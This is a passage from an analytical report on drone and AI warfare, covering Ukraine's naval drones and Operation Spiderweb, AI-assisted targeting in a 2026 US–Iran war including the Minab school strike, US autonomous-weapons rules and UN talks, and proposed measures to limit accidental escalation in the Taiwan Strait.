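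Some of this experience applies to Taiwan. Ukrainian boats travelled hundreds of kilometres to reach their targets, and the Taiwan Strait is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Landing ships would also have to come to the defender. But the strait is much better defended than the western Black Sea. China has the world's largest navy by number of ships, and could cover an invasion with aircraft, helicopters and its own drones. Russia could not bring in ships from other fleets to replace its losses, because Turkey had closed the straits into the Black Sea to warships of the countries at war.

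Time may be the most important difference between Ukraine's situation and Taiwan's. Ukraine's boats sank those three ships over 33 days, after almost two years of war in which engineers had improved the boats and crews had learned to use them. The ships were often alone or lightly escorted. Taiwan's boats might have a few days to stop a large, escorted fleet that had chosen when to sail, and China would probably attack the boats' bases first. Ukraine's experience in the Black Sea supports combining drone boats with missiles and good intelligence much more than it supports relying on boats alone.

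### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones that it had smuggled into the country. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes the operation as follows:

1. Over about 18 months, Ukrainian agents brought some 150 drones into Russia and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins.
2. They loaded the cabins on to trucks and hired Russian drivers, who apparently did not know what they were carrying, to park near the bases at set times.
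3. Operators opened the roofs remotely, and 117 drones flew out. The distance was so short that Russian air defences had almost no time to react.
4. After the launch, the trucks blew themselves up, leaving Russia with less evidence to study.

The operators controlled the drones from outside Russia through Russian mobile phone networks. Because such connections are slow and unreliable for flying, each drone ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that kept it stable and on course between commands.

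Operators selected the aircraft to attack, but software may have helped with the final approach. Ukraine had studied old Soviet bombers in a museum to find weak points such as fuel tanks, and CSIS thinks image-recognition software was probably trained on them too. There is no public confirmation that the software guided an attack. Even if it did, Spiderweb succeeded mainly because of smuggling and planning.

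Estimates of the damage differ widely. TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* (2026) gives the Ukrainian and Russian figures, and Air Data News reports what American officials told Reuters.

| Estimate by | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed | Value of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 41 | About half of those hit | $7 billion |
| American officials | Up to 20 | About 10 | Not given |
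| Russia | 11 losses in all | Not given separately | $26 million |

The values are even less reliable than the counts. Ukraine's figures work out to an average of $171 million for each aircraft hit, including those Russia could repair, which seems high for old bombers. Russia's figures work out to $2.4 million per aircraft, which seems far too low for models no longer in production. The American estimate is probably the best of the three because its source had satellites and less to gain from the result. By that estimate, Ukraine used about 12 drones for each aircraft destroyed. At the CSIS price of $600 to $1,000 per drone, those 12 cost at most $12,000, excluding the trucks and 18 months of secret work.

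The operation did not succeed everywhere. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) found damaged or destroyed aircraft at four bases and reported that munitions meant for a fifth, Ukrainka, exploded on the way. The plan depended on surprise and on a network that Russia could switch off. Russia has since cut mobile internet in many regions during drone alerts.

Russia's defence ministry admitted that Spiderweb had damaged several aircraft and called the operation a terrorist attack. Five days later Russia launched more than 400 drones and over 40 missiles at Ukraine in what it described as retaliation. But it had already launched 472 drones, a record at the time, in the hours before Spiderweb, so it is hard to know how much of the later attack was a response.

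Some of the bombers, including the Tu-95, can carry nuclear weapons as well as the conventional missiles that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to destroy them, but in Moscow's view the attack also reduced Russia's nuclear forces. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on important facilities if the attacks would disrupt its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soufan Center judged in *Is Ukraine's Drone Attack a Turning Point in the War?* (2025) that the operation had disrupted Russia's nuclear deterrent.

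Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and the attack was less dangerous than it looked. Ukraine did not target the land-based and submarine-based missiles that make up most of Russia's second-strike force. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear attack would follow. Russia had also not used nuclear weapons after earlier Ukrainian drone attacks on bomber bases, or after drones struck radars in 2024 that warn it of incoming nuclear missiles.

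The same operation by a nuclear power would be much harder to interpret. Suppose American drones came out of containers near Chinese airfields during a fight over Taiwan and destroyed bombers that were hunting American ships. Some Chinese bombers can carry nuclear weapons too. Chinese leaders would have to decide within minutes whether the attack was part of a conventional war at sea or the start of an attempt to disarm them, and they might search every container near a missile base for more drones. In the first-strike model, hidden drones like these make waiting look worse to their target. Cheap drones can therefore threaten nuclear-armed aircraft parked in the open without the difficult technology needed to track submarines.

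### One-way drones and interceptors in the Gulf

Iran and the United States have both used one-way attack drones in the 2026 war. Iran has sent Shahed drones, together with missiles, against American bases and neighbouring Gulf states. The United States, which had spent years trying to shoot down Shaheds, used LUCAS, a drone modelled on them, in combat for the first time. A LUCAS drone costs about $35,000.

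Most estimates put a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, while a modern Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Suppose Iran launches 100 drones at $35,000 each, and the defenders fire two Patriot interceptors at every one:

100 × $35,000 = $3.5 million for the attack

100 × 2 × $4 million = $800 million for the defence

Ukraine has developed a cheaper defence, a small drone that chases and rams the attacker. Powers notes that the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that funds these drones, puts their price at under $2,000 each. If it took three of them to stop each Shahed, defending against 100 Shaheds would cost less than $600,000, which is less than the attack would cost. The cost advantage can therefore move from the attacker to the defender even if the attacking drone stays the same.

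In practice, defenders mix these methods with guns, fighters, jamming and cheap guided rockets, so they rarely pay the price of a Patriot interceptor for every drone. Spending $8 million to save a crowded barracks may also be worthwhile. Supply is a more serious problem, because manufacturers make roughly 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors a year and the imaginary raid would use 200. Patriot interceptors fired at drones are no longer available against ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones cannot stop, and those used in the Gulf cannot defend bases near Taiwan.

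A state can take advantage of this by sending cheap drones first and missiles later. The method would suit China at least as well as Taiwan, since China makes more drones and could also use them to exhaust Taiwan's air defences before an invasion.

Iran has achieved a form of denial at sea. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November, nine months into the war, Iran was still striking the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively closed. Merchant captains and their insurers may stay away after a few attacks, but a government that has decided to invade Taiwan would accept much heavier losses. The closure of Hormuz is therefore better evidence of how drones and missiles support a blockade than of whether they would stop a landing.

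### Maven and 13,000 targets

On the American side, the largest change was in planning attacks. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, from a White House account, that these included over 2,000 command targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Most of the weapons were ordinary missiles and bombs, and people used an AI system, Maven, to help decide where to send them.

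Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a conference in March that once a user has identified a target, Maven suggests which unit could best attack it, with what weapon and from which direction. The user can then start the process by clicking on the screen. Anthropic's Claude helped to produce and rank lists of targets. After an attack, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude was only one part of Maven, so reports that a chatbot ran the campaign are misleading.

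Officially, a person reviewed every target before the order to strike. The time available for each review depended on how many people shared the work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and they compare a 20-person team with 2,000 people in 2003, but neither figure shows how many people checked targets in Iran.

If 20 people had each worked 12 hours to review the first day's 1,000 targets, each target would have received about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, it would have received 24 hours. The figure for Iran was probably well above 14 minutes, because staffs prepare many of the targets for an opening attack long in advance and more than one team takes part. But part of the labour saving that makes Maven attractive is time people once spent looking at targets.

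The software's ability to recognise objects was also limited, at least at first. Pentagon data published in 2024 and quoted by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. Developers have probably improved it since then, but at these rates human approval would be a poor safeguard if the person merely accepted the software's answer.

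Speed did not bring victory either. By July the commander of the campaign had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A government with a system that finds targets faster can damage an enemy sooner, but it still cannot know whether the enemy will give up.

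### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while other accounts give up to 175. The strike is the best-documented error of the campaign. It was an unintended engagement because planners had misidentified the building, although the missile apparently hit the one they had chosen.

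The site had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Staff reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old images, but nobody corrected the entry.

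More recent pictures would have helped. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that they showed new walls and a separate entrance. Public information also showed a school there. American practice includes an optional extra check of the intelligence behind a target, called vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. Klare reports a preliminary assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts could be true if the error began in an old database and software then passed it on to the target list. Automation bias may have made reviewers less likely to question the entry, but no public evidence shows what they were thinking.

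An officer with an hour instead of 14 minutes might still have approved the strike after studying the same old images for the whole hour. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that many such deaths come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing procedures "can speed up that type of error". More AI might also help prevent these errors, and some targeting experts want software to compare the military's list with public maps and send any disagreement to a person.

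Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how often similar mistakes occurred among the other 13,000 targets. The Minab strike became known because so many children died, whereas a mistaken strike on a warehouse with two night watchmen inside might never be investigated.

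In the Taiwan Strait, old data would be a smaller problem for strikes on ships, which move, than for strikes on buildings. But a defender that planned to strike ports, depots and command posts on the Chinese mainland would also need lists of those targets. An error like the one at Minab would then kill civilians in a nuclear-armed country during the first hours of a war, when its leaders were deciding how far to escalate.

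### Evidence from wars already under way

Neither war provides much evidence on whether massed drones prevent attacks. Ukraine had few of them when Russia invaded in 2022, so the invasion did not test a force like the one Taiwan is buying. Russia has not attempted a landing near Odesa since then. Ukraine's drone boats and missiles are probably part of the reason, but Russia also lacks the ships and is fighting a demanding land war.

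Iran is a more troubling case for advocates of deterrence through large numbers of drones. It had one of the world's best-known arsenals of cheap attack drones, yet Israel attacked it in June 2025, the United States joined in, and both attacked again in 2026. The threat of drone retaliation was not enough to deter them. But Iran's drones were a means of punishing an attacker at long range, and could do little to stop aircraft and missiles from reaching Iran. Their failure to deter is therefore less evidence against deterrence by denial, in which boats and drones would meet an invasion fleet close to shore. Iran's arsenal may also have deterred earlier attacks.

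The wars are an even weaker guide to crisis stability. A V2U that attacks the wrong vehicle in Ukraine adds to the casualties of an existing war, but the same mistake in the Taiwan Strait could be the first shot of a new one. Russian and Ukrainian commanders are already at war, so they do not have to judge whether an approaching drone means that one has started. The absence of a flash war between them is therefore not evidence that two armed swarms could safely patrol near each other in peacetime.

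Restraint towards countries outside the war is more informative, because Russia and the NATO states have remained at peace through years of drone warfare nearby, even when Russian drones entered Poland one night. But those governments usually had hours or days to decide what had happened. Taiwan can learn a great deal from Ukraine about cables, jamming and drone boats, but not how Beijing would react if one of those boats sank a coastguard ship before any war had begun.

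## Rules on human judgment and agreements to limit escalation

Whether an armed boat may sink a ship without human approval depends partly on rules its owner wrote long before the crisis. The most detailed public rules are American. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

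### What the American directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", although its glossary defines less important terms, such as "operating state". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. If it did, the department's procedure for approving autonomous weapons would be pointless. A commander can exercise the required judgment earlier, by deciding which weapon to launch, where it may search and for how long.

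Testing has to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and engineers have to test it again after they change its software. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", rather than to the lowest possible level, while still meeting mission objectives. It gives no number, so in the earlier example of 1,000 patrolling drones, an official could call either a 5 per cent or a 45 per cent monthly risk of a wrongful attack acceptable.

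Many autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. These officials check the testing, training, legal review and limits on time and area. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or place of use requires a new review.

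The following weapons are exempt from senior review, though not from the rules on testing and human judgment:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases with people on them, or crewed craft, from sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones, again if they fire only at equipment;
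- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment.

Much of what went wrong in the imaginary flash war is covered by the exemption for jamming and the one for protecting drones, which the Pentagon added in 2023. If an operator had been supervising the boats, neither the jamming nor the defensive missile fire would have needed senior review, even though the operator would have had only seconds to step in. Senior officials might be more likely than a single weapon's engineers to notice the problem of how two countries' defensive rules interact.

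The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The requirements for testing and human judgment would still apply, but senior officials would not check that the weapon met them. A crisis over Taiwan would be an obvious reason to request a waiver.

### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security's example of the scattered tanks shows how hard these rules are to apply. Suppose a scout sees 12 tanks on a road and an officer sends a swarm to destroy them. The directive lists "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a group an operator can select, so the attack begins as semi-autonomous. When the swarm arrives 20 minutes later, the road is empty. At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks could be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres.

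| What the swarm does next | How the directive treats it |
|---|---|
| Attacks tanks that a sensor has followed without a break since the sighting | Semi-autonomous: these are still the tanks the officer selected |
| Sends back video so that the officer can select each tank again | Semi-autonomous |
| Attacks any tank of the same model within ten kilometres | Autonomous: needs senior review or a waiver |
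| Attacks tanks that its software judges to be from the original 12 | Unclear |

The unclear case is the one most likely to occur under jamming. The weapon could count as semi-autonomous because the officer selected this formation, and a semi-autonomous weapon may use software to find and identify what its operator selected. But the formation is no longer a discrete group, and the software now determines whether a tank under some trees was one of the 12. If the software can recognise only the tank's model, the weapon is attacking a type of tank rather than a specific group.

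Under the directive, a homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only selected targets are in the area it searches. If the tanks were sighted 30 seconds ago, they could have moved only 250 metres, and the search area would be about 0.2 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, the area would be 1,600 times as large and may well contain tanks from other units. If the same test is applied to the swarm, the case for calling it semi-autonomous is therefore weak unless something has tracked the tanks in the meantime.

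Commanders may not use a weapon outside its approved class, so an officer whose swarm is approved only as a semi-autonomous weapon should order it to break off if it loses track of the target formation. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended" to engage, and an investigator cannot determine intent from wreckage. A revised directive could resolve this by limiting how old a sighting can be before a person must select the targets again.

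During a war, a drone strike on a tank from the wrong enemy unit would usually be lawful and might not trouble anyone. Before a war, the same kind of mistake in the Taiwan Strait could sink a ship that no one had decided to attack.

### The revision that Trump ordered

The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, so outsiders could not tell what, if anything, had changed. Any changes may stay partly secret because the memorandum also requires a classified annex.

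The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and senior review is an obvious candidate. However, it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a commander could have without approving any attack beforehand. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only to complain that America's competitors neglect it.

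A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He also warned that an enemy might trick a badly tested weapon into killing people in an allied country so that the ally restricts American access to its bases. Losing bases in Japan during a war over Taiwan could hurt the United States far more than losing the drones.

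Senators have also proposed putting limits on autonomous weapons into law and creating a repository of incidents. Neither proposal binds the Pentagon unless Congress enacts it. The Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself, but it would need Congress to change a statute. A repository would improve the poor record of accidents, especially if it included near misses and errors by human operators.

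The targeting doctrine that Bloomberg described in June is separate from the directive and may affect human control more. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), from a Russian outlet with state funding, summarises Bloomberg's findings. Its headline says that the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI, but its text claims only that AI will have a more important role. That role could still weaken human control without breaking the directive. If software proposes a ship and an officer approves it after two seconds, the missile that hits it still counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

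The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly limit how the government uses their AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links this instruction to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

### Judgment, control and involvement

Campaigners and many states prefer to describe the human role as "meaningful human control". *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), urges governments to act now to preserve it. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For the rest, it recommends limits on targets, area, duration and scale, with a person able to intervene in time.

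Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, this wording can mean either approving each shot or setting limits before launch.

In 2018 China told the UN that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them narrowly. The definition covered only weapons that are lethal, act without human intervention at any stage, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and teach themselves to exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict less than it seems to when compared with the American position, which sounds less strict. In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, with similar features, and acceptable ones.

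The table shows how the standards differ by applying each one to a loitering munition that has no radio, searches a 10 km by 10 km area of sea and attacks any landing ship it recognises.

| Position | Standard | Result for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Appropriate human judgment | Permits it after senior review or a waiver |
| Britain, 2022 | Context-appropriate human involvement | May permit it, if choosing the box and the time counts as involvement |
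| ICRC | Meaningful human control | Probably forbids it, because nobody can intervene |
| China, 2018 and 2022 | No weapons with all five features | Permits it, because it does not teach itself |

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

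In September 2026 an expert group met to finish a draft framework. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the final day, IANS reports, citing the Washington Post. They removed requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. According to Human Rights Watch, the text also no longer mentioned explainability or traceability. It still described human control and judgment as necessary to comply with the law.

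American policy already contains much of what the American delegation removed. Directive 3000.09 requires technology that relevant staff can audit and explain, and includes "traceable" and "reliable" among its principles for military AI. 谭 (2026) also points out the resemblance in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's state news agency Xinhua. The United States may have wanted to keep its options open while it rewrote the directive, or it may object to promising other countries what it is willing to require of itself.

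The final version also drops the draft's general reference to international law and refers only to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. A framework confined to humanitarian law has little to offer in a crisis, when an autonomous weapon could start a war. Before any shots were fired in the Taiwan Strait, the most relevant rules would be the UN Charter's limits on force and the law of the sea.

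The convention's review conference followed on 16 November. A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3.30 the text contained neither. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

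The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Even if the talks produce a binding protocol, states would then have to ratify it, so it is unlikely to affect the drones that the United States, China and Taiwan deploy before 2029.

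### For and against a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Those laws require someone to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the military gain from an attack against the expected harm to bystanders. If a commander releases a weapon into a large area for several hours, it may kill people without anyone having made that comparison, and holding anyone responsible may be hard. JURIST cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which found that 98 states support negotiating binding rules or are open to it.

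A treaty could also ease the pressure that Horowitz and Laird describe, in which each side automates because it fears the other will, but only if states have some confidence that their rivals will comply. States agreed to ban blinding laser weapons under the same convention in 1995, and armies have not adopted them on any scale, even though the ban has no inspectors. But blinding lasers were never central to any country's defence, whereas jamming gives every buyer of cheap drones a strong reason to want autonomy.

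The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia argues that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. That law does apply to attacks with any weapon, but the argument is weaker as a reason to reject new rules, since governments have often added specific treaties to general principles, as they did for mines and chemical weapons.

A more serious objection is that a ban would be hard to verify. Inspectors could count missile silos during the Cold War, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software will wait for an order. Even an inspection of the code would show only the version installed that day. A state that obeyed a ban might therefore weaken its defence against a neighbour that secretly ignored it. Limits on visible conduct, such as where armed drones may patrol, are much easier to check than limits on autonomy.

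States that fear invasion may also refuse to give up a cheap means of defence. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which its supporters negotiated outside the UN convention after consensus talks disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because of the threat from Russia. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons will now also have to look outside the convention. A treaty made that way might mainly bind countries that had no plans to use massed autonomous drones.

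Taiwan cannot join the convention because it is not a UN member. It could promise to follow a protocol, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept the promise as one between equals.

A treaty would probably do more to protect civilians than to prevent escalation. A weapon that complied with the law could still cause inadvertent escalation by sinking a nuclear-armed submarine, which is a lawful target in wartime.

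### What the Cold War navies agreed

Rules for how two navies behave when they meet are separate from rules about a weapon's design. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It obliged captains to keep well clear of one another, banned mock attacks such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and required standard signals and advance notice of dangerous exercises.

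The agreement had no inspectors. Each navy could see what the other's ships did, and the two sent complaints through naval attachés and discussed them at an annual meeting. Dangerous encounters became less common, although better political relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the improvement. The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

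In 2014 the American, Chinese and other Pacific navies adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea that borrows some of these ideas. It is voluntary, does not cover coastguards or militia boats, and relies on somebody on the bridge being able to answer a signal. The measures below would extend the approach to drones, though none would stop a government that had decided to widen a conflict.

| Measure | Route to escalation it blocks | What the other side can verify |
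|---|---|---|
| Incidents agreement for autonomous craft | Accidental: collisions and misread manoeuvres | Conduct at each encounter, but not the software |
| Marking and announced behaviour | Accidental: taking a routine patrol for an attack | The markings, and how the craft behaves in peacetime |
| Exclusion zones near nuclear forces | Inadvertent: appearing to threaten a second-strike force | Entry by aircraft and boats, but seldom by undersea vehicles |
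| Hotlines | Accidental or inadvertent, after an incident | That somebody answers, but not that the explanation is true |
| Recall functions | Accidental: an error that continues or spreads | A demonstration only |

### An incidents agreement for autonomous craft

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement of this kind in 2021. Its most useful rule for drones may be the ban on aiming weapons, which would include switching on a targeting radar near the other side's craft. In the imaginary flash war, 12 boats did this, and the eastern boats' software treated it as grounds for firing. The rule is also unusually easy to verify, because the other side's receivers can detect a radar as soon as it starts transmitting.

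Other parts of the 1972 agreement are hard to apply to drones. A captain can judge what "well clear" means in fog or a crowded channel, but a programmer has to specify a distance. If the agreed distance is 500 metres, a rival can repeatedly send boats to 501 metres to see what happens. The agreement also relied on officers who could explain their actions at the annual meeting. A drone's owner would have to bring its sensor records instead. Sharing the drone's track and radio transmissions might settle many complaints without revealing its code.

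Beijing might refuse to take part. Chinese officials have objected that safety rules encourage more American patrols near China by making them less risky. The objection has some merit, since Lin-Greenberg's research suggests that governments send craft more readily when they expect less danger. The Soviet Union was interested in such rules because it wanted protection for its own large ocean-going navy. China's interest may also grow as its navy and drones operate farther from home.

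### Marking and announced behaviour

A craft could show a special light or broadcast a code that identifies it as uncrewed. Its owner could also announce that it will turn away if another vessel comes close and will fire only on a person's order. These measures would help a frightened crew tell a patrol from an attack.

Marking drones as uncrewed has disadvantages for their owner. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey were much more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft, so a mark showing that a vehicle has no crew may invite attack or seizure. An enemy can also exploit announced behaviour. For example, a rival who knows that a boat always turns away can herd it out of the area it was guarding.

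The other side can test an announcement by approaching the boats many times in peacetime. After 100 encounters in which the boats turned away, a navy would have good reason to expect them to turn away the next day, but the owner could install different software that night. The 1972 agreement suggests that signals are still worth having. A Soviet captain could also have signalled one thing and done another, but both navies gained from signals that were usually honest.

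### Exclusion zones near nuclear forces

States could agree to keep armed or tracking drones away from submarine bases, missile fields, early-warning radars and nuclear command posts. Only this measure in the table directly addresses the danger that a correctly identified target belongs to a second-strike force. A zone 60 kilometres wide would also give the defender 20 minutes to react to a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour, but far less time to react to a missile.

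Exclusion zones would be difficult to apply at sea. A government cannot declare a small one around a hidden submarine without revealing where it is, so it would have to declare a large patrol area and accept that rivals would learn roughly where to look. Rivals would also have trouble proving that no undersea vehicle had entered the area. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement offers little help, since it set no fixed distances and did not cover submerged submarines.

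Zones would also have military drawbacks. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders might want to attack ports that conventional and nuclear submarines share. China could also move conventional forces into a zone for protection. An agreement covering peacetime would be easier to reach, and its main purpose would be to prevent drones used for tracking from causing alarm.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement leaves both countries free to send autonomous drones near each other's nuclear forces, and neither country can check whether the other is complying with it.

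### Hotlines

A hotline cannot prevent the first exchange of fire between machines. But in the flash war, the duty officers would still have had time to call each other before the drones launched from each coast reached the middle of the strait.

A crisis channel has to be set up beforehand, and somebody has to answer it. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China stopped using its direct line to Taiwan's mainland affairs office in 2016. It has tended to cut contacts to show displeasure, which makes them least available during a crisis, when they are needed.

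Cold War experience suggests that regular contact between officers works better than a telephone kept for emergencies. American and Soviet naval officers knew from their annual meetings whom to contact and how the other side recorded incidents. For drones, duty officers on each side could agree in advance on a few standard messages, such as "this craft is out of our control" or "we have ordered a recall". The recipient could not be sure a message was true, but could see whether the drones turned round.

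### Recall functions

A recall order tells drones to return, ditch or disarm. It could stop 60 copies of the same software from repeating an error if someone notices in time and the radio works. Jamming blocks the order, and an enemy who copied the code could disarm the whole force. To guard against the same risk, NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system. That requirement seems to rule out giving a rival any direct means of stopping American drones.

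The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement has no equivalent for massed drones, because each ship had a captain who could change course. American nuclear bombers are a closer comparison. Crews on alert followed a procedure known as "fail-safe", which allowed them to fly towards the Soviet Union as far as a set point but required them to turn back unless they received a coded order to continue.

One-way drones could follow the same rule at the middle of the strait, crossing it only on a new order. The neighbour could then block an attack on its mainland by jamming that order, so the owner would lose some of its ability to punish the neighbour. Its ability to stop an invasion would suffer much less, because the short-range boats and drones defending its beaches would never need to cross the line.

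Without inspecting the code, the neighbour could still watch exercises in which the drones turned back and see whether the owner also bought drones with too little fuel to go farther. Taiwan could adopt such a rule without a treaty, a seat at the UN or Beijing's consent. The participants in Shugart's wargame favoured the same unilateral approach for the United States.
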